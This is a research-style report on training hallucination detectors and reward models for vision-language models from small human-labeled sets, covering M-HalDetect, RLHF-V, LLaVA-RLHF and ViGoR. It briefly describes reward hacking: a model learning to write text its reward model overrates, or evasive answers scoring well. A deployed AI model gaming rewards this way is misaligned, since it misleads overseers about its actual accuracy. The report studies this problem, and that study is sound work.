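# Using small sets of human hallucination labels to produce large AI-labeled training sets for vision-language models

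## Background: how a few human labels can govern many AI labels

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and some text and answers in text. These models write captions, answer questions about photographs, and read charts and screenshots. They also make statements that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. The problem has persisted as the models have improved. In *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people checked long captions written by Google's Gemini-3-Pro and found errors in 26% of the captions of natural scenes and 90% of the captions of film posters.

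Developers have to find these errors before they can train models to avoid them. People can do this, but slowly, so developers often have people label a few thousand outputs and an AI system label many more. The larger set then depends on the small human-labeled one. In this report, an AI labeler is any model that assigns hallucination labels, whether a developer trained it for the job or only prompted it.

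### Labeling one caption

Suppose a photograph shows a gray cat beside a blue kettle, with two cups to the right of the kettle. A model generates this caption: "A gray cat sits beside a red kettle. Three cups stand to the left of the kettle, with a spoon in front of them." The caption contains at least nine claims that a person can check.

| Claim | Kind | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cat | object | accurate |
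| The cat is gray | attribute | accurate |
| There is a kettle | object | accurate |
| The kettle is red | attribute | hallucination (it is blue) |
| The cat is beside the kettle | relation | accurate |
| There are cups | object | accurate |
| There are three cups | count | hallucination (there are two) |
| The cups are left of the kettle | relation | hallucination (they are on the right) |
| There is a spoon | object | hallucination (there is none) |

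The older scheme for classifying hallucinations covers objects, attributes and relations, according to *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a hallucination-detection competition. Later schemes add categories such as miscounting and misread text. In fine-grained annotation, people label sentences, phrases or single words, so they must decide how much text to mark. Annotators in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) were instructed to mark the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct. If an answer mentions "a red kettle" and only the color is wrong, they should mark just "red". Annotators still disagree, and the competition's data preserve this by giving a span marked by one annotator in three a value of 0.33.

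Labeling hallucinations by hand is slow because annotators must check every claim against the image. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) has annotators check every sentence for whether the objects exist, how many there are, their color, position and action, and any text in the scene. For captions averaging over 200 words, Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 17 yuan for each caption with errors and 12 for each one without. At the error rates they found, the average was about 15 yuan per caption, so 100,000 captions would cost roughly 1.5 million yuan.

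One judgment on the whole response costs less. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, showed workers two responses to the same image, asked which had fewer hallucinations, and gathered 10,000 such choices for $3,000. But each choice provides little information. If the kitchen caption is paired with one that gets the kettle and cups right but invents a child at the table, the annotator has to weigh one large error against four small ones. Whichever caption wins, the label does not record which words were wrong or what color the kettle is. *RLHF-V*, by Yu, Yao and colleagues, adds that training on such rankings takes a lot of data, because it has to identify which of the many differences between two responses led to the preference.

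### Three uses of an anchor

The most direct method is to train a model on the anchor. Training adjusts the model until, given an image and a sentence, its output matches the annotators' labels. A detector marks which parts of an output are hallucinated, while a reward model gives a score that can be used to train or filter another model. The same network can do both, since the probability it assigns to "accurate" can serve as the score. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, trained reward models of this kind on 16,000 labeled descriptions. The kitchen caption would enter such a set with its four errors marked, and the trained model would then label captions of other kitchens that no annotator has seen. If the annotator had missed that the cups are on the wrong side, the example would have taught the model to accept a wrong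 "left".

Alternatively, the developer can leave the labeler unchanged and put the human work into its prompt. The prompt in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) has a model copy a response exactly, put tags around each unsupported span, name the type of error, and estimate how likely three human annotators would be to agree. A developer could add the kitchen caption, with its four marks, as a worked example. The prompt can also include human-checked text about the image. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), Xiao, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 existing annotations of the objects in each image along with the description it had to judge. With a record that reads "cat, gray; kettle, blue; two cups, right of kettle", a labeler can find all four errors by comparing the caption with the record. But it would also flag a real teaspoon that was missing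 from the record.

The remaining use is a spot check. After the AI labeler has finished, people label a random sample of its items and compare the labels to estimate how often it errs. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), people graded 200 model responses, 50 from each of four tasks, without seeing the grades from the model Qwen3.5-Flash, and agreed with it on 95.5%. Agreement alone can mislead, because a labeler that never flags anything would reach 95% on a set where 95% of statements are accurate.

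Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately avoids the problem. Sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that the labeler flags, and specificity is the share of accurate statements that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the sample includes the kitchen caption, and the labeler flagged "red", "spoon" and "gray". It caught two of the four hallucinations, a sensitivity of 50%, and left four of the five accurate statements unflagged, a specificity of 80%.

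### How the labels enter training

The crudest method is filtering, which drops the outputs that the labeler flags and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Sun and colleagues tried this with their reward model, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The retrained models scored between 81.2 and 81.8 on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 81.0 for the original 7-billion-parameter model. Results on two hallucination benchmarks and one general benchmark hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suspected that their reward model was too weak and that filtering gives a model no negative feedback. If the kitchen caption is filtered out, for example, the model does not learn that "red" was wrong.

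Rejection sampling, or best-of-*n*, makes more use of the scores. The model writes, say, 16 captions for the kitchen photograph, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. After doing this for many images, the developer fine-tunes the model on the kept captions. The method can only pick from what the model already writes, so if all 16 captions mention a spoon, the chosen caption will too. It also tends to pick captions that the reward model has overrated, because an inflated score makes a caption more likely to be chosen.

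Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the bad outputs as well. It needs preference pairs, each a better and a worse response to the same prompt. An AI labeler can supply them by ranking two responses, or by marking errors that a second model then rewrites. The older route trained a reward model on such pairs and then applied reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs pursues the same objective:

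$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt (for a vision-language model, the image and the text), *y_w* is the better response and *y_l* the worse one. π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training. The score *s* (*s_w* for the better response, *s_l* for the worse) therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely a response has become since training began. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the reference, and larger values keep it closer. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the scores, multiplied by β, into a number between 0 and 1, which in the theory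 is the probability that a judge would prefer *y_w*. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all pairs.

In the kitchen example, the corrected caption is *y_w* and the original is *y_l*. Both scores start at 0, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the corrected caption by 2 and lowers that of the original by 3, the scores differ by 5. Multiplying this difference by a β of 0.1 gives 0.5, so σ gives 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47.

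Each training step makes *y_w* more likely and *y_l* less likely, with the largest updates coming from pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to their labels. When the labels are correct, these are the pairs the model most needs to learn from. But if a labeler has swapped the two responses, that pair's influence on training grows as the model learns the correct ranking from other pairs.

### RLHF-V: human labels with no scaling step

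Yu and colleagues trained directly on human corrections, without an AI labeler. They had a model named Muffin respond to 1,400 prompts, and people rewrote the segments that were wrong. The resulting responses averaged 64.4 words, with 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5% and attributes for 10.0%. Each original and its correction form a preference pair that differs only in the corrected segments, and a modified DPO loss weights the corrected words five times as heavily as the rest.

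On 146 test prompts, the share of responses in which people marked any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of that drop came from another part of the recipe, fine-tuning on VQAv2, an older human-labeled set of questions about images. This step alone lowered the share to 65.1%. It did not reduce the rate of invented or misidentified objects, so the corrections seem to account for the fall in those errors from 33.6% to 21.9%.

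The same experiments provide the best evidence here for using fine-grained labels instead of whole-response ones. About 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate as much as roughly 2,000 of the rankings that Sun and colleagues had collected. Some of the advantage may come from the source of the text, since the corrections addressed Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings compared responses from a different model. Hallucinations kept falling as the number of corrections grew, but each additional correction requires a person to read another response.

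### How researchers measure hallucination

Three measures describe a labeler's performance. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated. Recall (*R*), also called sensitivity, is the share of hallucinations that the labeler flags. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The labeler that flagged "red", "spoon" and "gray" has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.57.

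All three depend on the unit of counting. The same labeler gets a perfect score if errors are counted by sentence, because both sentences contain an error and both received a flag. Scores can be very low if errors are counted by word or token (the word fragments that models process). On the real errors in Gemini-3-Pro's captions, Wang and colleagues measured a token-level F1 of 0.12 for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and 0.07 for GPT-5.4. The best systems in the 2026 competition scored higher against that competition's human labels, with an average overlap of 0.51 reported by Vázquez and colleagues. Overlap is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. The two results are not directly comparable, because the competition's responses came from smaller open models and human writers.

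The other measures describe the model that writes the text. CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, has an instance version and a sentence version:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

For long outputs, researchers usually treat the whole caption as the "sentence". The original metric recognizes only the 80 object types labeled in COCO, a standard photo collection. In the kitchen caption, those are the cat, the cups and the spoon, and only the spoon is hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 1/3. Deleting the spoon would lower the score to zero, even though the caption would still call the kettle red and give the wrong number and position for the cups. The score also depends on how the request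 is worded. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that LLaVA's CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption".

Their alternative, POPE, asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", half of them about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common across the dataset, or because they often appear with objects in the image. POPE's main metric is F1 with "yes" as the positive answer, so a model that always says "yes" scores 66.7. One of the tested models in effect did this. The test covers only whether objects are present, not what a model writes unprompted. Mistakes in the COCO labels also carry over into the test.

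*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines both approaches on 1,004 newly annotated images. For free descriptions, it reports CHAIR; Cover, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions; Hal, the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object; and Cog, the share of mentioned objects that appear on a list of things a model is likely to imagine. It tests attributes and relations only through yes/no questions, where precision and recall refer to questions whose true answer is "no". Hal therefore doesn't measure wrong colors or counts. The metrics can also rank models differently. In the original results, GPT-4V had a worse Hal than Qwen-VL (30.7% against 23.6%) but a better CHAIR (4.6% against 5.5%) and Cover (67.1% against 49.4%).

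MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, covers more, with 96 open questions on attributes, counts, spatial relations and other topics. GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the image, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. Its grades matched people's in 94% of cases on responses from two models. Yu and colleagues still judged it unreliable at detecting hallucinations because the text it works from is incomplete, so they had people do that part of the grading. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

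That last weakness extends to CHAIR and Hal, which would give a perfect score to the caption "A cat." for a photo of a cat. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that reduce hallucination while a model generates text. On the model LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR_s correlated positively with the share of real objects mentioned (0.73), and Hal with Cover (0.70). They did not test methods that retrain the model, so for DPO and rejection sampling we need a coverage figure to tell whether a drop in CHAIR or Hal means the model perceives images more accurately.

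## M-HalDetect: a reward model trained on 16,000 labeled descriptions

Training an AI labeler on a small human-labeled set of vision-language outputs goes back to M-HalDetect, a dataset that Gunjal and colleagues built in 2023 at the data-labeling company Scale AI. Other researchers had already trained reward models on human labels for single sentences and phrases, but only for text models. Gunjal's team applied the method to image descriptions, and their labels cover wrong attributes and relations as well as invented objects.

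The descriptions came from InstructBLIP, one of the strongest open vision-language models of the time, and about 30% of the text was hallucinated. Newer models hallucinate far fewer objects. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) had five models caption photographs from COCO. They found that 28.2% of the objects LLaVA-1.5's captions described as present were absent, compared with 5.7% to 8.9% for four newer models. Annotators building a similar dataset from a newer model's captions would have to check three to five times as many objects as with LLaVA-1.5 to find the same number of hallucinated ones.

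### The descriptions and their labels

Gunjal and colleagues took 4,000 photographs from COCO's 2014 validation set. They avoided the training set because a model trained on its captions might repeat them. InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions of each photograph in response to a randomly chosen request. The first requests came from InstructBLIP's training data and produced rather uniform answers, so the researchers added their own requests, which ask for colors, shapes, textures and people. They used 12,800 of the 16,000 descriptions for training and 3,200 for testing. *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx, 2024) reports that the public release is smaller, with 10,979 training descriptions and 3,164 test descriptions.

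Ten annotators did the labeling. To qualify, each had to score at least 85% on the example tasks in a training course. They split each description into segments and gave each segment one of four labels. The examples here refer to the kitchen photograph.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The objects exist, and their description and relations fit the image | "A gray cat" |
| Inaccurate | An object is absent, its description is wrong, or an interpretation is implausible | "a red kettle" |
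| Analysis | A subjective interpretation that the image does not directly show | "The room has a cozy atmosphere" |
| Unsure | The annotator cannot choose any of the other labels | "The cups belong to a matching set" |

Annotators sometimes choose between the Analysis and Inaccurate labels by judging how plausible a statement is. If a description adds that the cat is waiting for its tea, one annotator may accept this as interpretation and label it Analysis, while another may label it Inaccurate.

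### Errors that the labeling rules create

When a sentence had too many segments, annotators could skip a few words, and Gunjal and colleagues counted all unmarked words as Accurate. This is harmless for the words they noticed annotators skipping, such as connectors and openings like "The image features". But the rule allows skipping in crowded sentences, where errors are easiest to overlook. If an annotator marked only "Three" and "a spoon" in the second sentence of the kitchen caption, the wrong "left" would enter the anchor as Accurate.

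The researchers use two other rules to convert segment labels into sentence labels, and both label more text as hallucinated. Under one rule, a single Inaccurate segment makes the whole sentence Inaccurate. For example, "A gray cat sits beside a red kettle" gets this label even if only one of its five claims is wrong. The label is correct if it means only that the sentence contains an error, but it doesn't show which claim is wrong. The researchers expected this rule to add little noise because few sentences in the data are partly wrong. Their appendix gives more reason for concern, because it describes sentences with errors as either wholly wrong or wrong in just a few words.

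The remaining rule labels any sentence with an Unsure segment as Inaccurate. If the annotator could not tell whether the cups match, the labeler learns to treat the sentence about them as a hallucination. These extra hallucination labels do not offset the hallucinations that annotators skip, because the two kinds of error affect different content. One-sided errors also do not average out as the labeler processes more text.

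Annotators can disagree even when they follow the rules. Two of the researchers independently labeled the descriptions of 10 images. They disagreed mostly about whether a segment was Accurate or Analysis, or whether it was Accurate or Inaccurate. When a single attribute was wrong, some people marked only the attribute and others marked the whole phrase. Whitehead and colleagues estimate from the published results that annotators agree on about 86% of segments.

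The definition of a hallucination may also cause systematic errors. A description can name an object without claiming that it is present, as "a bench for people to sit on" does with people. Hsu and colleagues list M-HalDetect among the datasets that do not separate such mentions from false claims. In their tests, trained detectors flagged an average of 56% of these mentions, at a threshold that flagged only 10% of correctly named objects. They did not train those detectors on M-HalDetect, however. Its annotators read whole phrases, so they may often have recognized that a phrase like the bench example makes no false claim. The problem matters more for newer models, because such mentions make up 4% to 5% of the objects they name, compared with 1.3% for LLaVA-1.5, and that share is not far below the newer models' hallucination rate.

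Any errors in the labels also affect later research, because M-HalDetect is still used as a test, and a wrong label makes a correct judgment count as a mistake. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a detector that reads a model's internal attention signals. The detector's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.87 over four models, meaning it gave a hallucination a higher risk score than an accurate item in 87% of random pairings. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) uses the dataset to check a new reward model.

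### From labels to a reward model

InstructBLIP has an image encoder, a language model (Vicuna), and a component between them, the QFormer, which selects the image features relevant to the prompt. InstructBLIP's last layer normally gives a probability for every possible next token. Gunjal and colleagues replaced it with a classification head, a small layer that gives a probability for each label. They kept the other weights as a starting point because earlier work had found that this makes reward models more robust.

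The model processes the image, the prompt and the full description in one pass. During training, the loss is computed only at the last token of each segment, which carries the label. The prediction at the end of "A gray cat sits beside a red kettle." can draw on the whole sentence and everything before it. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human label. The researchers trained Vicuna and the new head and left the rest of the model unchanged. When they trained only the head, accuracy and F1 were about 20% lower.

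The reward model has versions for whole sentences and for segments. The binary version merges Analysis into Accurate, while the ternary version keeps it separate. The results on the test descriptions follow, with F1 averaged over the classes and weighted by class size.

| Unit | Classes | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 2 | 79.2% | 78.4 |
| Sentence | 3 | 71.4% | 70.8 |
| Segment | 2 | 83.9% | 83.2 |
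| Segment | 3 | 77.2% | 76.9 |

The ternary scores are lower mainly because the task is harder. The ternary sentence model did about as well as the binary one when its Accurate and Analysis predictions were merged.

The segment scores are higher than they would be in practice because the researchers gave the model the human segment boundaries. New descriptions lack these boundaries, so the researchers could not use this version to score them. Finding the boundaries is much of the difficulty. Detectors that Whitehead and colleagues tuned on 10,000 of the descriptions had an F1 of at most 32 when they had to locate the segments themselves.

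The binary segment model scores 83.9%, close to the estimated human agreement of 86%. Gunjal and colleagues expected a limit about there, since no labeler can always agree with annotators who contradict each other. More labels of the same kind also helped little. In a test that trained only the last three layers of the language model, F1 was 71.4 with a quarter of the 12,800 descriptions, 73.9 with half and 74.1 with all of them, so about 6,400 would have produced nearly the same labeler. The extra money might have been better spent on having several people label the same descriptions, although the researchers did not test this.

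Within a year, a prompted model could label sentences about as well as the trained model. Whitehead and colleagues gave GPT-4o written instructions and one worked example, and it reached an F1 of 79.6, compared with 78.4 for the trained model. GPT-4 Turbo reached only 73.2 with the same method. A developer with access to GPT-4o therefore no longer needed thousands of training examples to label sentences, but still needed human labels to find out which prompted model was accurate enough.

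### Why the binary model over-rewarded analysis

To compare whole descriptions, Gunjal and colleagues combined the sentence predictions into one score:

$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i$$

Here *m* is the number of sentences and *p_i* is the probability that sentence *i* is not hallucinated. A perfect score is 0, and higher scores are worse. Dividing by *m* keeps a description from getting a worse score just because it is longer.

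In early experiments, the binary model gave very good scores to subjective analysis. The researchers suspected this was because analysis is easier to recognize as not hallucinated than a factual sentence. To confirm that "Three cups stand to the left of the kettle" is accurate, the model has to count and locate the cups, but it can classify "The room has a cozy atmosphere" as not hallucinated from the wording alone.

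Suppose a description has two factual sentences and the model gives each a 0.8 probability of being accurate, for a score of 0.22. Adding two sentences about the atmosphere, each with a probability of 0.99, improves the score to 0.12, even though the factual sentences are no more accurate. Rejection sampling with this score would pick descriptions with more commentary and less factual content.

This is an error in the anchor's design and would occur even if the annotators had labeled every segment correctly. Merging Analysis into Accurate put easy and hard examples in one class, and the easy ones then scored higher. The ternary model separates Analysis from Accurate, and the researchers used it for all further scoring because they found the bias to be less of a problem. But if *p_i* is the sum of the Accurate and Analysis probabilities, a sentence about the atmosphere will still get a nearly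 perfect score. The paper defines *p_i* only as the "non-hallucination" probability and does not specify how the score treats Analysis.

### Fine-grained DPO

The researchers also trained InstructBLIP directly on the human labels, without the reward model. M-HalDetect has no preference pairs for ordinary DPO, only descriptions with good and bad segments. Fine-grained DPO (FDPO) therefore treats each segment as its own training example:

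$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta k)\big], \qquad k = \begin{cases} s & \text{for a preferred segment}\\ -s & \text{for a dispreferred segment}\end{cases}$$

The score *s* is defined as in DPO, but *y* is now a single segment, and *x* includes the image, the prompt and all the text before that segment. Accurate segments are preferred and Inaccurate ones are dispreferred. The published formula also sets *k* to minus infinity for segments that training should ignore. Taken literally, this would make the loss infinite, so the intent must be to leave these segments out of the average.

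Gunjal and colleagues used a β of 0.5. If training lowers the log-probability of "a red kettle" by 2, *k* is 2, σ gives 0.73, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. For "A gray cat", the loss falls when the log-probability rises. A label error reverses the direction, so if the annotator missed a wrong "left", training would make it more likely.

FDPO also gives the model less guidance than the corrections in RLHF-V. Training on a corrected caption raises the probability of "blue", while FDPO only lowers the probability of "red", so the model might then write "blue", "green" or just "a kettle". However, FDPO only requires annotators to mark errors, not write corrections.

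### What people found in the new descriptions

To test both methods, people labeled new descriptions of 50 other COCO images. The score is the share of truthful words, excluding words labeled Analysis. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, and at temperature 1, it samples the next token from its predicted probabilities.

| Model | Method | Reward-model score (lower is better) | Truthful content |
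|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Original, temperature 0 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| InstructBLIP | FDPO ignoring analysis, temperature 0 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| InstructBLIP | FDPO ignoring analysis, temperature 1 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| InstructBLIP | FDPO penalizing analysis, temperature 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| InstructBLIP | FDPO penalizing analysis, temperature 1 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 16 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
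| InstructBLIP | Best of 64 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | Worst of 64 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| LLaVA | Original, temperature 0 | 0.383 | 0.805 |
| LLaVA | Best of 16 | 0.159 | 0.834 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Original, temperature 0 | 1.26 | 0.476 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Best of 16 | 0.595 | 0.707 |

FDPO cut the share of untruthful content from 29% to 17%, a 41% reduction. Choosing the best of 64 descriptions cut it to 13%, a 55% reduction. The results for FDPO and choosing the best of 16 are too close to rank on 50 images.

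The clearest evidence that the reward model works is the gap between the descriptions it scored highest and lowest. When it scored 64 descriptions of each image, all from the same model, people found 87% of the content truthful in the highest-scoring descriptions and 53% in the lowest-scoring ones. The reward model mislabels one sentence in five, but it can still separate good descriptions from bad ones, partly because each score averages over several sentences and some of the random errors cancel out.

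Systematic labeling errors are harder to detect in these results because the people who graded the new descriptions also followed the M-HalDetect labeling instructions. If those instructions lead annotators to skip errors in crowded sentences, the graders would have skipped such errors too, and all the truthful shares would be somewhat too high.

Penalizing analysis did not help. When the researchers treated it as dispreferred, truthful content was 0.70 at temperature 0, about the same as before training, and only 0.58 at temperature 1. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a subjective sentence, such as "Overall, the image captures the hustle and bustle of a busy city street". The researchers suspect that penalizing these sentences makes the model less likely to stop, so it keeps writing after it runs out of accurate things to describe and starts to invent details. They did not test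 this explanation, for example by comparing description lengths, but it fits the larger drop at temperature 1. Reducing analysis also could not have raised the score directly, because the measure excludes it.

### Transfer to LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl

A labeler is much more useful if it also works on models whose outputs nobody has labeled. Gunjal and colleagues used the same reward model, trained only on InstructBLIP's descriptions, to choose the best of 16 from each of two other open vision-language models, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. Truthful content rose from 0.805 to 0.834 for LLaVA and from 0.476 to 0.707 for mPLUG-Owl.

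The abstract overstates the gain for mPLUG-Owl. It gives a 57% reduction in hallucinations, but in the results table the untruthful share falls from 52.4% to 29.3%, a reduction of 44%, which is the better figure to cite. The other three percentages in the abstract (41%, 55% and 15%) follow from the table. The 57% figure also appears on Scale AI's page for the paper and is still in the abstract that Gunjal and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2024.

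The reward model's scores don't always agree with human ratings. It gave LLaVA's best-of-16 descriptions the best score in the table, 0.159, compared with 0.26 for InstructBLIP's best-of-64 descriptions. But people rated the LLaVA descriptions less truthful, at 0.834 compared with 0.87. LLaVA may make mistakes that InstructBLIP rarely makes, so the labeled descriptions would include few examples of them. With only 50 images, the difference in human ratings could also be partly chance. Across all the results, the reward model's scores correlate strongly with human ratings, and the researchers suggest using the model for early tuning decisions but not as a replacement for human grading.

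### Vaguer descriptions and slow selection

After training, some of the descriptions looked slightly more generic, and Gunjal and colleagues thought they might have become less precise. That is likely, since annotators can mark "a red kettle" as wrong but have no label for a description that leaves out the color or the kettle. Like CHAIR, the share of truthful words doesn't count omissions, so some of its rise from 0.71 to 0.83 may have come from descriptions that claimed less.

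The researchers proposed training further reward models for descriptiveness and informativeness. Later work has put similar ideas into practice. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a judge prompt that counts coverage of the important content toward the score and penalizes hedging when the image is clear. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards captions for being complete as well as correct, and its results suggest that both rewards are necessary. CapRL, a captioning model trained without a correctness reward, did 1.3% worse than its starting model on a hallucination measure, while CCCaption's model did 0.5% better than its own starting model.

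M-HalDetect also does not produce a large AI-labeled training set. FDPO used only the human labels, and the reward model was used only to choose among finished descriptions. For the 50 test images, best-of-64 meant generating and scoring 3,200 descriptions and discarding all but 50. Gunjal and colleagues considered this far too slow for a real product, which would have to write 64 answers to deliver one. As a next step, they proposed using the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, so that the extra computation would happen during training and the finished model would need to write only one answer.

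## ViGoR and LLaVA-RLHF: human-trained reward models that score unlabeled images

Two other projects from the same period went further than M-HalDetect and used a reward model's scores to train a vision-language model. LLaVA-RLHF (Sun and colleagues, September 2023) used the scores in reinforcement learning. ViGoR (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used them for rejection sampling, which produced a training set of about 25,000 captions that no annotator had judged.

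### LLaVA-RLHF: a reward model that reads human-written facts

The anchor in LLaVA-RLHF is the set of 10,000 comparisons in which workers chose the less hallucinated of two responses. Sun and colleagues trained a vision-language model on these choices to give each response a single score, *r*. The standard loss for this kind of training resembles the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

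Suppose the reward model gives the kitchen caption 0.2 and a corrected version 1.2. The difference is 1, so σ gives 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so they can rank two responses to the same prompt but don't show whether either one is free of errors.

In reinforcement learning, the vision-language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because no annotator sees these responses, the model may learn to write text that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. The reward model can also misread images. If it fails to detect that a kettle is blue, it won't lower a caption's score for calling the kettle red.

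Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model facts about the image as text, such as human-written captions and the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. They found that this reduced reward hacking and improved the results. The reward model can check a claim against the text, as GPT-4 could when Xiao and colleagues gave it a list of each image's objects. The model being trained doesn't get these facts, so it has to learn to identify the kettle's color from the image.

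Human captions help LLaVA-RLHF's reward model only with images that someone has already described. Short captions also omit most of what a long response mentions, so the model still has to judge the rest from the image. ViGoR's reward model doesn't need an existing description of the image, so it can score responses about any photograph.

### How ViGoR built its training set

Yan and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and Amazon, hired 15 professional annotators, who judged 15,440 captions in about three weeks. When a sentence had an error, the annotators classified the error as an invented object, a wrong attribute, a wrong relation, a wrong location or an unreasonable guess. They also noted whether each sentence offered a thoughtful interpretation and rated the caption's level of detail. Unlike M-HalDetect's annotators, they listed what the caption had missed.

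The reward model has the same design as the captioning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, and outputs its assessment as text. To assess a sentence, it receives the image, the caption up to the end of that sentence, and a prompt to assess the last sentence. A perfect reward model would mark both sentences of the kitchen caption as wrong.

A second score needs no human labels. A program extracts the nouns from the caption, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that can search for almost any named object, looks for each one in the image. Objects it finds raise the score, and objects it can't find add a penalty. In the kitchen photograph it should find the cat, the kettle and the cups, but not the spoon. The score doesn't cover attributes or relations, so it doesn't penalize "red" or "left".

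With both scores in place, the rest of the process ran without annotators:

1. LLaVA wrote five captions for each of 25,574 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of varied and often crowded scenes. This produced 127,870 captions, about eight for every caption that people had judged.
2. The reward model and the detector scored all of them. Yan and colleagues scaled each set of penalties by its variance and added the two together.
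3. They kept the caption with the smallest total penalty for each photograph, using the positive scores to break ties.
4. They deleted every sentence that mentioned an object judged to be absent.
5. They fine-tuned LLaVA on the remaining text, which took seven hours on eight GPUs.

The deletion step is crude. If the kitchen caption were selected, the step would delete the whole second sentence because it mentions the spoon, even though the sentence also correctly says there are cups. That would leave "A gray cat sits beside a red kettle," and LLaVA would be trained on this sentence, including the wrong color, as if it were correct.

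The annotated captions and the scored captions also came from different photographs. Yan and colleagues had found ADE20K scenes too taxing for annotators, so they trained the reward model on annotated captions of simpler COCO photographs and then used it to score captions of ADE20K scenes. Crowded photographs give the model more objects to confuse, and people spot-checking its labels on them would face the same difficulty as the annotators. The main paper doesn't report the reward model's accuracy on either collection, so the evidence that it worked comes from the captioning model trained on its choices.

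### What the two scores contributed

Yan and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rank four captions for each of 300 COCO photographs. One caption came from the original LLaVA and one from each of three retrained versions. The table gives the retrained versions' average ranks, where 1 is best.

| Criterion | Detector score alone | Human-trained score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
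| Hallucination | 2.26 | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| Counts | 2.27 | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| Attributes | 2.25 | 2.47 | 1.99 |
| Relations | 2.26 | 2.49 | 1.98 |
| Relevance | 2.25 | 2.49 | 1.99 |
| Reasoning | 2.30 | 2.46 | 1.97 |
| Detail | 2.06 | 2.96 | 1.97 |
| Average | 2.24 | 2.55 | 1.97 |

Four ranks add up to 10, so if GPT-4V allowed no ties, the original LLaVA's average rank was about 3.24. Each score improved on that by itself, and combining them worked best. The detector score, which needed no new human labels, did better than the human-trained score, whose labels took 15 people three weeks. Much of the difference in their averages comes from the ranking for detail, where the human-trained score alone ranked 2.96, barely better than the 3.01 that the other ranks imply for the original model. Choosing captions with the fewest predicted errors may have favored captions that described less.

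The other rows are suspiciously similar. The detector score doesn't measure whether an attribute or relation is right, but the model trained on it ranked almost the same on attributes (2.25) and relations (2.26) as on hallucination (2.26). GPT-4V may have formed one overall impression of each caption and repeated it for every criterion. Yan and colleagues justify using an AI judge by citing research in which GPT models agreed closely with people, but they don't report a human check of these rankings. The rankings show that GPT-4V preferred the new captions, which is weaker evidence than the human grading of M-HalDetect's descriptions.

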